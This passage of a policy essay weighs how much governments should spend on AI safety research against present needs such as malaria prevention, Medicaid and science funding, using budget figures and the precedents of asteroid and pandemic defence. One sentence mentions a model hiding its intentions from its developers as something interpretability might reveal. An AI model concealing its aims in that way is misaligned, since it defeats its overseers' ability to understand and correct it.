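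The way a government pays for the research also matters. Ten billion dollars spread over 330 million Americans is about 30 dollars each for the decade. The spending would cut each person's risk of death by about 1 in 120,000 at the break-even point in the earlier calculation. No taxpayer loses anything comparable to a life, and each pays a small amount for a small reduction in their own risk. Curran says her argument does not affect such self-interested reasons.

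A contractualist can answer that the same 30 dollars from everyone could have paid for the patients' treatment, but the same is true of the money for roads, museums and weather forecasts. Either a government must fund none of these until it has met every urgent medical need, or people may spend some of their shared money on small benefits for themselves. Most people believe the second. If they are right, AI safety research has the same standing as other public safety measures.

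### What a government owes, and to whom

Curran's philanthropist may help anyone in the world, whereas a government spends money it has collected by law from particular people, who therefore have a special claim on that money. A government's duty to its own citizens strengthens the case for AI safety research relative to foreign aid, because a global catastrophe would kill citizens too. It does not strengthen the case relative to domestic medical care, which also benefits citizens and often helps them sooner and with more certainty.

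Many people also think that a government should give priority to the worst off. Suppose that AI research would prevent 100 deaths spread evenly across the population, while clinics in poor districts would prevent 80 deaths among the poorest tenth for the same money. If every death counts equally, the research is better. If a death among the poorest tenth counts one and a half times as much, the clinics score 120 and the research 105. Standard cost-benefit analysis makes no such adjustment, so a programme can pass it even if the government funds the programme by cutting services for the poor.

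Rights set a firmer limit than priority does. A state that owes every defendant a fair trial cannot close its courts, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. If people have a similar right to food, shelter or basic medical care, a government must guarantee these before it compares the benefits of other programmes. AI safety research could then use only the money left over. But citizens can also claim a right to protection from deadly threats, one of the oldest reasons for having a state. No government can remove every risk, so this can only be a right to reasonable precautions. Whether it covers AI depends on how likely the danger is and how much it would cost the government to reduce it.

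Future people cannot vote or pay taxes, so it is less clear that a government represents them. Yet states routinely act for citizens who are not yet born, for example when they sign permanent treaties or issue bonds that the next generation will repay. That supports a duty to leave later citizens a country they can live in, but not obviously a duty to ensure there are as many of them as possible. Some countries have created commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations. Thorstad thinks these help, but that voters would probably reject any system of government that gave the future much more weight than they do.

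In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt examine justice, equality, freedom, legitimacy and democracy. They find that each seems at first to conflict with longtermism, but that the conflicts are less obvious on closer inspection and some of these values may even support it. This is plausible for small budgets, because a government that maintains free institutions and prevents a disaster that would hit the poor hardest serves both present and future people. The conflict becomes much clearer if a government has to close hospitals to pay for prevention.

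### What a democracy may ask of its citizens

Shulman and Thornley try to avoid choosing between these theories by asking what a democratic government could adopt and keep. Their argument has three steps:

1. A policy that imposed heavy costs for the sake of possible future people would lose the support of most citizens, because most people care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.
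2. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis would not, because it asks people to pay roughly what protection is worth to them.
3. This second policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, so even longtermists should prefer to campaign for it.

Shulman and Thornley would also let cost-benefit analysis include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, as well as what they would pay for their own safety. In one precedent, the Justice Department noted that the benefits of a rule on wheelchair access would justify the costs if people who do not use wheelchairs valued access at only pennies each. If Americans would give an average of 5 dollars a year for the sake of the long-run future, the government could spend 1.65 billion dollars a year on it. Shulman and Thornley would use this money mainly for refuges, which would save few people alive today but might allow survivors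 to rebuild.

They also want longtermists to commit to this limit in politics, in private as well as in public. Otherwise other citizens may suspect that longtermists would use any power they gained to impose greater sacrifices, and may refuse to cooperate even on measures that would benefit everybody. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to care more about the future, and if enough people changed their minds, a democracy could spend more with their consent.

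The argument from democratic acceptability protects the majority better than the worst off. Voters might accept an AI programme funded by cutting medical care for a poor minority, and the programme could also pass a cost-benefit test. To rule this out, a government needs a separate principle about rights or fairness. Although the argument permits such cuts, Shulman and Thornley's 10 billion dollars over a decade is small enough to raise without them.

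### Does the compromise secure enough for the future?

The claim that ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much depends on steeply diminishing returns. Shulman and Thornley imagine an engineered disease with a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people. Such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25.

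That gain is smaller but not negligible. With 100 trillion expected future people, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth 250 billion lives in expectation. A strong longtermist would want both measures even if only one passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. Even if "almost as much" accurately describes the reduction in risk, the remaining difference can matter enormously to a longtermist.

The shortage of AI safety researchers better supports the claim. Even a government that cared only about the distant future could not usefully spend hundreds of billions of dollars on research next year, so for now the two policies would fund much of the same work. They would differ more over slowing AI development, which could delay medical advances for people alive today while lowering the risk for everyone who comes later. They would also differ over research that takes many decades to produce benefits,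 because discounting at 7 percent a year makes those benefits almost worthless in a cost-benefit analysis.

### Do people value their own risk as the calculation assumes?

Shulman and Thornley say that their policy is worth its price to citizens, and they value each expected death prevented at 7 million dollars. Chevalier's estimate for asteroid defence implies a value of only about 750,000 dollars. At that value, Shulman and Thornley's 400-billion-dollar package as a whole would break even only if it cut the ten-year risk of catastrophe by about 0.58 percentage points, more than even their preferred estimate of 0.5.

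The AI portion might still pass. Its 10 billion dollars would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 65,000. If the risk is 1 percent, that means removing 1.4 percent of it. This is much harder, but a reasonable person could believe that a decade of good research would achieve it. The argument for a modest AI budget therefore holds even if people value protection from catastrophes far less than protection from dangers at work.

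It is even less certain how much people would pay to help future generations. The figure of 5 dollars a year is an illustration. The surveys about extinction measured moral judgements rather than willingness to pay, and someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad could still vote against a tax to prevent it.

People also do not always want what is in their interest. Shulman and Thornley admit that most people find catastrophes hard to imagine and that politicians gain little by preventing them. Governments can sometimes act in their citizens' interests before being asked, as they often do in public health. But if voters understood the risks and still refused to pay, the appeal to democratic acceptability would count against the spending. A few billion dollars over a decade might never become an election issue, whereas a programme costing 1 percent of GDP would need lasting public support.

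### How much each position would support

| Position | Support for AI safety research | Standing of present needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong longtermism without limits | As long as it lowers the risk more than other uses of the money | Give way to very small cuts in the risk of extinction |
| Longtermism if the risk stays high | More than now, but with no claim to unlimited funds | Often as valuable as reducing existential risk |
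| Person-affecting view | Up to the value of the protection it gives living people | Compete on lives saved per dollar |
| Contractualism, as Curran applies it | Little for remote catastrophes, more for likely accidents | Come first when people face death or severe harm |
| Rights to basic needs | From what remains once the state has met those rights | Come first up to a guaranteed minimum |
| Cost-benefit analysis plus citizens' moral commitments | About $1 billion a year on Shulman and Thornley's figures, and more if citizens would pay for the future | Compete on equal terms |

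CAISI currently receives about 10 million dollars a year. Strong longtermists, defenders of person-affecting views and supporters of cost-benefit analysis can all favour an increase from that level, and can agree on raising federal spending to around 1 billion dollars a year if they think the research has a fair chance of working. A strict contractualist would object if the money could instead save identifiable people from near-certain death, and someone who believes in a right to basic care would first ask whether the government had provided it.

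Spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year requires either strong longtermism or much better evidence that the money would protect people alive today.

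## Present needs that compete for the same money

Whether AI safety research takes anything from people in need depends on the size of its budget and on which programmes would lose money. Obernolte wants 100 million dollars a year for CAISI, an amount the US government spends about every seven minutes. It spends the equivalent of 1 percent of GDP every 16 days.

### Three budgets compared with the whole

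In fiscal 2026 the U.S. government spent 7.40 trillion dollars, took in 5.40 trillion and ran a deficit of 1.99 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). These totals are rounded to the nearest 10 billion dollars, so spending another 100 million or even 1 billion usually wouldn't change them.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) implies that 1 percent of GDP is about 320 billion dollars, slightly more than Gilson's figure of 310 billion. The table compares three possible AI safety budgets with existing spending. The Medicare, Medicaid and food assistance figures come from Ready, Salazar and Verboon (2026), and the global health figure comes from the White House (2026).

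| Spending | Yearly amount | $100 million as a share | $1 billion as a share | $320 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal spending, 2026 | $7.40 trillion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 4.3% |
| Medicare, 2025 | $988 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 32% |
| Defence appropriations, 2026, projected | $885 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 36% |
| Medicaid, 2025 | $668 billion | 0.015% | 0.15% | 48% |
| Food assistance (SNAP), 2025 | $106 billion | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3 times as much |
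| Global health aid, 2026 | $9.4 billion | 1.1% | 11% | 34 times as much |
| National Science Foundation, 2026 | $8.75 billion | 1.1% | 11% | 37 times as much |

A budget of 320 billion dollars would be about four times what NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) receive together. To fund it from existing discretionary spending, Congress would have to cut every other discretionary programme, including defence, by about 17 percent. A billion dollars is a small part of the whole budget, but a cut of that size would hurt a single science agency or aid programme.

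### Why a saving seldom reaches another programme

Suppose Congress closed CAISI and wanted to spend its $10 million on mosquito nets for African children. CAISI's money comes from the commerce, justice and science bill, while global health aid comes from the State Department and foreign operations bill. Each of the twelve yearly spending bills has its own ceiling, called an allocation. The members who write the commerce, justice and science bill can spend the $10 million on something else in that bill, but they cannot move it to another bill.

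The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its 2027 draft as a balance between law enforcement, national security, economic development, research and space exploration. The draft would give the FBI 11.5 billion dollars. If CAISI lost its money, that money would be more likely to go to the FBI or the 2030 census than to malaria control.

Most federal spending lies outside these bills. Mandatory programmes and interest account for 75 percent of it in 2026 and will reach 80 percent in 2036, according to CBO projections cited by the House Budget Committee (2026). If Congress tightened the rules for food assistance, the government would borrow less, but CAISI would get no more money until Congress appropriated it. Expanding CAISI doesn't take away anyone's pension either. But CBPP's *Non-Defense Discretionary Programs* stresses that "discretionary" does not mean less important.

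Congress has sometimes capped total discretionary spending, as it did for fiscal 2024 and 2025 in the 2023 debt-limit agreement. Under such a cap, more money for one programme means less for the others, unless the spending is exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending in 10 Graphs* lists the exemptions, which include emergencies, disaster relief, fighting wildfires and the census. In fiscal 2020, the first year of the pandemic, exempt spending came to 615 billion dollars, nearly 2 percent of today's GDP. Congress can evidently find that much money, but in that case it was responding to a crisis that was already killing people.

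The stopgap law now in force adds another obstacle by barring agencies from starting new programmes unless Congress makes an exception, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). A new grant programme for AI safety would need such an exception. Congress put present needs first in this case, making special provision for WIC, which helps poor mothers and young children buy food, and for the federal disaster relief fund.

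These barriers matter less over several years. CBO (2026) calculates that Trump's 2027 budget would add $2.4 trillion to discretionary defence spending over ten years and cut $2.6 trillion from other discretionary spending. A president and Congress that can consider shifts of that size could also move a billion dollars between AI safety and child health. Congress as a whole does choose between AI testing and mosquito nets, even if a member of the science subcommittee can reasonably say that the choice is not hers.

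### The nearest rivals are other sciences

The same appropriations bill funds NSF and CAISI. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $3.96 billion for NSF, down nearly 55 percent from $8.75 billion. According to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, the House committee approved $7.0 billion, a cut of 20 percent. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposes $8.8 billion.

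The House cut would reduce NSF's main research account by only 10.3 percent, but that account would also have to pay for science education, which had its own 938 million dollars in 2026. If education is included in both years, the cut is about 21 percent.

Obernolte's figure would add 90 million dollars to CAISI's budget. The two chambers' proposals for NSF differ by twenty times that amount, so an increase for CAISI need not have much effect on overall funding for basic science, but it could still displace particular projects. Ninety million dollars would pay for about 300 university grants of 300,000 dollars each, a typical size for NSF.

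Taking the money from NSF could also weaken AI safety research, because the field recruits from university departments that depend on NSF. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes Eric Yu, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who said a shortage of funds had limited his computer science department to three new graduate research scholars. This is one person's account of one department, but if it is typical, cutting NSF to expand CAISI would reduce the number of people trained for the jobs that the expansion created.

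Most of the pressure that AI puts on science budgets comes from a programme to promote the use of AI in research. In July 2026 the administration pledged 5 billion dollars for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kratsios told the House science committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, although he expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The money will pay for research awards, data and facilities that help scientists make discoveries with AI, which is mostly not safety research by the definition used here. The pledge is 500 times CAISI's yearly budget, so a biologist who loses a grant to AI spending is far more likely to have lost it to this programme than to safety testing.

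Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, welcomed an earlier instalment of about 300 million dollars from the Energy Department but worried that it came alongside the proposed NSF cut. He told Liu that the agencies should do all of this work and that it is "not a competition". That is sensible advice for whoever sets the total budget, but it doesn't help a subcommittee that has to divide a fixed allocation.

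Medical research is funded through a separate spending bill, so it competes with AI safety less directly. The White House wants to cut NIH funding from about 47.5 billion dollars to 41 billion, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, published by ASME, a society of mechanical engineers. ASME calls this a 5 billion dollar decrease, though the two figures differ by 6.5 billion. Either cut would be larger than any AI safety budget that a member of Congress has proposed.

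### Lives that money can save now

The best argument for present needs is that some lives are very cheap to save. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has in recent years estimated that its most effective programmes save a life for roughly 5,000 dollars. Many of these programmes protect young children in Africa from malaria. In randomised trials, child death rates were about a sixth lower in villages that received insecticide-treated nets than in villages that did not. There is no comparable evidence that AI safety research saves lives.

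100 million dollars would save 20,000 people at 5,000 dollars a life. Most of them would be among the poorest people in the world, so anyone who gives moral priority to the worst off has a further reason to help them first.

American programmes cost far more per life saved. Wyse and Meyer, in *Saved by Medicaid* (2025), compared death rates among poor adults in states that expanded the public health insurance programme and states that did not. They estimated that the expansions saved about 27,400 lives, at a cost of 5.4 million dollars each. This figure leaves out the pain and debt that insurance also spares people.

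Governments have been cutting some of the cheapest programmes. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. In *The Lancet*, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected that the steep cuts, if they lasted, could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a plausible range of roughly 8 to 20 million. Congress has since kept much of the health money, so the true toll may be lower. According to the White House, funding for global health was 9.5 billion dollars in 2025 and 9.4 billion in 2026, although an appropriation doesn't guarantee that clinics receive the money.

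The White House's 2027 budget request would cut global health funding to 5.1 billion dollars and humanitarian aid from 6.9 billion in 2026 to 3.5 billion. The two cuts total 7.7 billion dollars, 77 times the yearly sum Obernolte wants for CAISI.

AI safety research can be held to the same standard. Suppose it costs 10 billion dollars over a decade, as in Shulman and Thornley, and a global catastrophe would kill 5 billion people. To match malaria prevention, the research would have to save 2 million lives in expectation by cutting the ten-year risk by 1 in 2,500. To match the Medicaid expansions while counting only American lives, it would have to save about 1,850 by cutting the risk by roughly 1 in 99,000. The table shows what share of the risk the research would have to remove, without discounting.

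| Programme to match | If the ten-year risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention, counting everyone | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Medicaid expansions, counting Americans | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The hypothetical research programme in the cost-benefit section removes 0.15 percent of the risk. If that risk were 1 percent, the programme would save American lives at a lower cost per life than the Medicaid expansions did. When lives saved worldwide are counted, it would cost about 133,000 dollars per life, 27 times the cost of saving a life through malaria prevention.

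Curran's point about certainty applies here too. A large net programme will almost certainly save thousands of people, so a government that wants to be confident of helping somebody should choose the nets.

A government that passes up the chance to save a life for $5,000 is open to moral criticism, whatever it buys instead. Supporters of AI safety research can correctly reply that nobody has proposed to buy bed nets with CAISI's money and that AI safety did not cause the aid cuts, but neither point answers that criticism.

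A better reply is that there are only so many cheap ways to save lives. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so at 5,000 dollars per death prevented, preventing them all would cost about 3 billion dollars a year. The real cost would be higher, because the last cases are the hardest to reach. A government could pay for much of that work and for a billion dollars of AI safety research with about 0.05 percent of its yearly spending. After that, the next dollar of aid would do less good than it does now, so AI safety research would not have to do as much good to be the better use of that dollar.

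The reply doesn't apply to spending 1 percent of GDP, which is 320 billion dollars a year. With that much, a government could restore the aid, double the budgets of NIH and NSF, and still have most of the money left for health care or food assistance.

### Harms that AI already causes

Some critics think the money should go to reducing the harm AI does today. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. NIST tested nearly 200 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that many of them falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. Police who rely on a false match can arrest the wrong person.

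Engineers can correct a biased algorithm, but safety testing can't restore jobs lost to AI. A translator who loses her work needs income support or retraining, and the White House wants to cut discretionary spending on training and employment from 7.5 billion dollars to 4.9 billion. That cut of 2.6 billion is far larger than any sum under discussion for CAISI, though it would come from yet another appropriations bill.

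Critics also argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from these harms. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. If the critics are right, arguing for AI safety research could harm people even if the research itself cost little.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society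 or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various AI risks worried them.

People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about one danger leaves less for another. Participants in all groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

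The experiments cannot show whether the same is true of governments. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence cannot use that hearing to examine fraud. The participants also answered immediately after reading a few headlines, while the critics fear the effect of years of news coverage. To test for that effect in governments, researchers would have to track what legislators debate and what agencies fund.

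Much AI safety research serves both present needs and long-run safety. A method that shows why a model reached a decision could reveal that it rejects job applicants because of their race, or that it is hiding its intentions from its developers. Better tests of whether AI agents stay within their permissions protect bank customers now and would matter even more with stronger systems. Methods for detecting fake video help fraud victims and courts, and could help a government check an alarming message during a crisis. The House committee wants the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, to support a national centre for AI and digital evidence forensics, according to COSSA, but its bill provides no additional money for one.

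Some AI safety research serves only one aim, either reducing present harms or preventing a future catastrophe. Examples are studies of racial bias in mortgage lending, which do little to prevent a catastrophe, and research on controlling a superhuman system, which does nothing for someone who has been denied a loan. An agency that funds both from one budget should state how much each gets, because the label "AI safety" doesn't show how the money is divided.

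### What voters have told pollsters

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup conducted the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology.

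The answers are weak evidence of voters' views on public spending. Rules have no visible cost to a voter, and the question did not mention taxes or cuts to other programmes. It also combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords would also have chosen the rules.

Voters have ranked AI low when pollsters asked them to compare it with other dangers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on AI risk among other subjects, polled about 2,400 American adults for *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. Asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. Even so, about 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI.

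That poll is old, and AI has become much more capable since then. It also measured which threat people thought was most likely, not where they thought the next billion dollars should go. To help Congress, pollsters would have to specify an amount and a competing use for the money. They could ask, for example, whether the government should spend an additional 1 billion dollars a year on AI safety research if the same sum could restore part of the aid for global health. Support would probably be well below 80 percent.

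### Who would pay

Raising 1 billion dollars a year through general taxes would cost about 3 dollars per person, while raising one percent of GDP would cost more than 900 dollars per person. On CBO's projections for 2026, to raise one percent of GDP Congress would need about 12 percent more revenue from the individual income tax, nearly 80 percent more from the corporate income tax, or nearly 18 percent more from payroll taxes. High earners would pay most of an increase in the individual income tax, but much of an increase in payroll taxes would fall on people with ordinary wages.

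Borrowing passes the cost to later taxpayers. That may be fair, since many of them would benefit if the spending prevented a disaster, but they would also inherit the debt the government is already running up. CBO (2026) expects federal debt to grow from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, even without a large new programme. If the government borrowed 320 billion dollars a year for ten years at 4.3 percent, the annual interest would then be about 138 billion, more than it now spends on food assistance. If it borrowed one billion a year instead, the annual interest would be 430 million.

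A levy on AI developers, or on chips as Jones suggests, would charge the companies that create the danger. Suppose companies bought 200 billion dollars' worth of AI chips a year for American data centres. A levy of half a percent would raise 1 billion dollars if they kept buying as many. Raising 320 billion would require a rate of 160 percent, and companies would buy far fewer chips or build their data centres abroad. A levy could therefore support a serious research programme, but not one on the scale of Jones's model.

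The companies that pay the levy would not bear all of its cost. Chip makers with high profit margins might lower their prices, and AI companies might charge their customers more. Universities would also pay, including those that use the chips for safety research, unless Congress exempted them. A levy based on a developer's revenue would spare universities and would be harder to avoid by moving data centres, but Congress would have to decide which of a large company's sales count as AI. Under the kind of rule that Gan models, customers would get worse service rather than higher prices.

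A levy would also ease the competition with other programmes if Congress used the receipts to cover CAISI's costs. If the receipts simply went to the treasury, CAISI would still need an ordinary appropriation and would still compete with NASA and the FBI. The Patent and Trademark Office's 5.2 billion dollars is in the same Senate bill, but applicants' fees cover the cost, so the office takes almost no room under the bill's ceiling. Congress could fund AI testing in the same way, with fees from the companies whose models CAISI examines. But an office that depends on those fees has a reason to keep the companies satisfied, so Congress should set the fees by law and make them payable whatever the tests find.

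## How governments and voters have treated other rare disasters

Asteroid strikes and pandemics are useful precedents for AI, because scientists warned Congress about both long before most voters worried about either.

### Asteroid defence

In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. That year Congress told NASA to plan a search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth. The agency was to find 90 percent of those at least one kilometre wide within ten years, according to a senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Kelly (2026). Other accounts date the order to 1995 or 1998.

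NASA began a sustained search in 1998, spent 3 to 5 million dollars a year on it for twelve years, and reached the target in 2010. About 1,000 objects of this size exist. Spacewatch (2026) reports that astronomers have found roughly 95 percent of them and that none of those found is a current threat.

The search showed that the asteroids astronomers had found would miss Earth. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact by an object one to ten kilometres wide at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next century. NASA had spent roughly 50 million dollars to help cut the estimated risk by a factor of twenty.

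In 2005 Congress gave NASA the harder target of finding, by 2020, 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, but it did not provide enough money for the work. For the next five years the search received less than $4 million a year, about 0.02 percent of NASA's spending and less than headquarters staff spent on travel, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that in 2014 the programme still had one full-time employee overseeing it.

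Funding began to grow after 2010, when the White House proposed a fivefold increase. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* puts it at about 150 million dollars a year in 2022, and The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts it at 200 million soon afterwards. Much of the new money paid for two spacecraft.

NASA's DART mission tested whether people could deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed the spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. NASA had defined success as changing Dimorphos's orbital period by at least 73 seconds, and the impact shortened it by about 33 minutes. Engineers now have a measured result to plan with, though one test does not prove that the method always works, and a real deflection would need years of warning.

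The second spacecraft, NEO Surveyor, is an infrared telescope meant to finish the search that Congress ordered in 2005. Tight budgets delayed it, and the delay made it more expensive. After a replan in 2022, its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and its launch slipped from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) now gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. The telescope needs 10 to 12 years to complete its survey, so NASA will probably finish the search in the late 2030s, more than 15 years after the 2020 deadline.

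Until then, most of the estimated 25,000 objects in this class remain unknown. According to an older NASA release, reprinted in I-Connect007's *NASA Approves Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope to Continue Development*, the agency had found about 40 percent of them. The B612 Foundation's *2024 Asteroid Institute Annual Progress Report* (2024) gives 30 percent for objects between 140 metres and one kilometre.

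### Pandemic preparedness

Pandemics are far more common than large impacts. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Covid-19 followed. At that rate, a new pandemic has roughly a 40 percent chance of starting in any given decade, though most would be milder than Covid-19.

An engineered pandemic could be much worse. Shulman and Thornley use forecasts from the site Metaculus to calculate a 7.6 percent chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They also cite a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, in which the median participant gave a 10 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100.

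Before 2020, preparedness funding tended to rise after a scare and then shrink. Congress raised civilian biodefence spending severalfold after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. When bird flu spread in 2005, Congress provided about 6 billion dollars for vaccines, drugs and planning. But the main preparedness grants that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives to states and cities fell from about 940 million dollars in 2002 to about 675 million in 2020, a cut of about half after inflation.

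The US government knew about the danger of a pandemic before Covid-19. In September 2018 it issued its first strategy to coordinate all federal work on biological threats, according to OMB (2023). In 2019 officials rehearsed their response to an imagined flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans, and concluded in a draft report that the government lacked the money to respond to one. Covid-19 later killed more than 1.1 million Americans.

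Earlier research helped scientists develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. They had studied coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines for years without knowing which virus would come next, and a vaccine entered human trials about two months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use.

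After such a disaster one might expect Congress to pay for preparedness. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed 65 billion dollars over seven to ten years, and Congress did not act on it. In March 2022 the administration asked for 88.2 billion over five years, as described in The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). The Hill's *Biden proposes $81.7 billion in spending to prepare for future pandemics* breaks down the health department's share:

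- $40 billion for developing and making vaccines, treatments and tests
- $28 billion for CDC, to track diseases and strengthen laboratories and the public health workforce
- $12.1 billion for research at the National Institutes of Health
- $1.6 billion for laboratories and information technology at the Food and Drug Administration

The same month, lawmakers dropped about 15 billion dollars for Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments from a spending bill. The administration was also inconsistent. It requested 842 million dollars for CDC preparedness in its regular budget, 20 million less than the year before, according to NACCHO, an association of local health departments.

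Congress never provided the 88.2 billion dollars. In December 2022 it passed a law that created a White House pandemic office and made modest changes to existing programmes. Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024) reports that the administration had reduced its request to 20 billion dollars over five years by the 2024 budget. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, estimated that at 2023 funding levels the government would fall 46.4 billion dollars short of its needs over five years.

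ASPR's estimate covers the period to fiscal 2027, but the government has since cut some of the work. In August 2025 the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In 2026 the country had better vaccine technology than before Covid-19, but not the lasting increase in funding that the 2022 plan called for.

### Expected loss, experience or a clear fix

If spending followed expected loss, each danger would receive about the same amount per expected death. The table gives a rough comparison. The asteroid estimate uses Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the next century and assumes an impact would kill every American. The pandemic estimate is the average of recorded deaths since 1918. The AI estimate assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years of a catastrophe that kills five-ninths of Americans.

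| Danger | Expected US deaths a year | Yearly spending | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 28 | $200 million (NASA) | $7 million |
| Pandemics | 19,000 | $842 million (CDC preparedness, 2023 request) | $44,000 |
| AI catastrophe | 190,000 | $10 million (CAISI) | $53 |

The asteroid row leaves out deaths from objects less than a kilometre wide, the pandemic row leaves out spending on vaccine development and the national stockpile, and the AI row leaves out grants from other agencies. But even if federal AI safety spending were 500 million dollars a year, it would come to about 2,600 dollars per expected death. If the risk from AI were a hundredth of the assumed level, CAISI's budget would come to about 5,300 dollars per expected death, still less than a thousandth of the figure for asteroids. Spending has not followed expected loss, at least as experts estimate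 it.

Recent experience explains more, although its effect on prevention is inconsistent. Anthrax and bird flu led to spending on preparedness, but Covid-19, which was far worse, led mostly to spending on the emergency itself. In fiscal 2020 alone, Congress exempted seven times the cost of the 2022 plan from its spending limits.

The timing of proposed changes in asteroid spending suggests that experience was not their main cause. The White House proposed its fivefold increase in asteroid spending in 2010, three years before a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. In early 2025, astronomers briefly estimated a chance of about 3 percent that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032. Soon afterwards, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget, which includes asteroid defence, by 47 percent, according to Live Science's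 *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*.

Asteroid defence seems to have benefited from having a well-defined fix. Congress can check a goal like "find 90 percent of them", and a telescope or a test spacecraft has a price and a launch date. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes the House science committee's three decades of interest in that goal. Even with a clear goal, the 2005 target went almost unfunded for five years, and in its 2023 budget the White House proposed delaying NEO Surveyor by two years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The 2022 pandemic plan also contained specific projects, but it cost far more than asteroid defence, and nobody could point to a date on which the country would be prepared.

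### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect prevention because voters do not reward it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this with data from more than 3,000 US counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they combined election results, damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They distinguished relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness spending beforehand, such as flood control.

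They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as frequent flooding or a Republican lean, could not produce the result. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote. By their estimate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

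Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not spending such as grants to clear debris. This suggests they respond to money they receive rather than to good disaster policy in general.

To estimate what preparedness achieved, Healy and Malhotra measured how damage changed after a county had received more of it:

1. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent.
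2. One percent of preparedness spending was 6.7 million dollars, and 0.105 percent of damage was 49.4 million.
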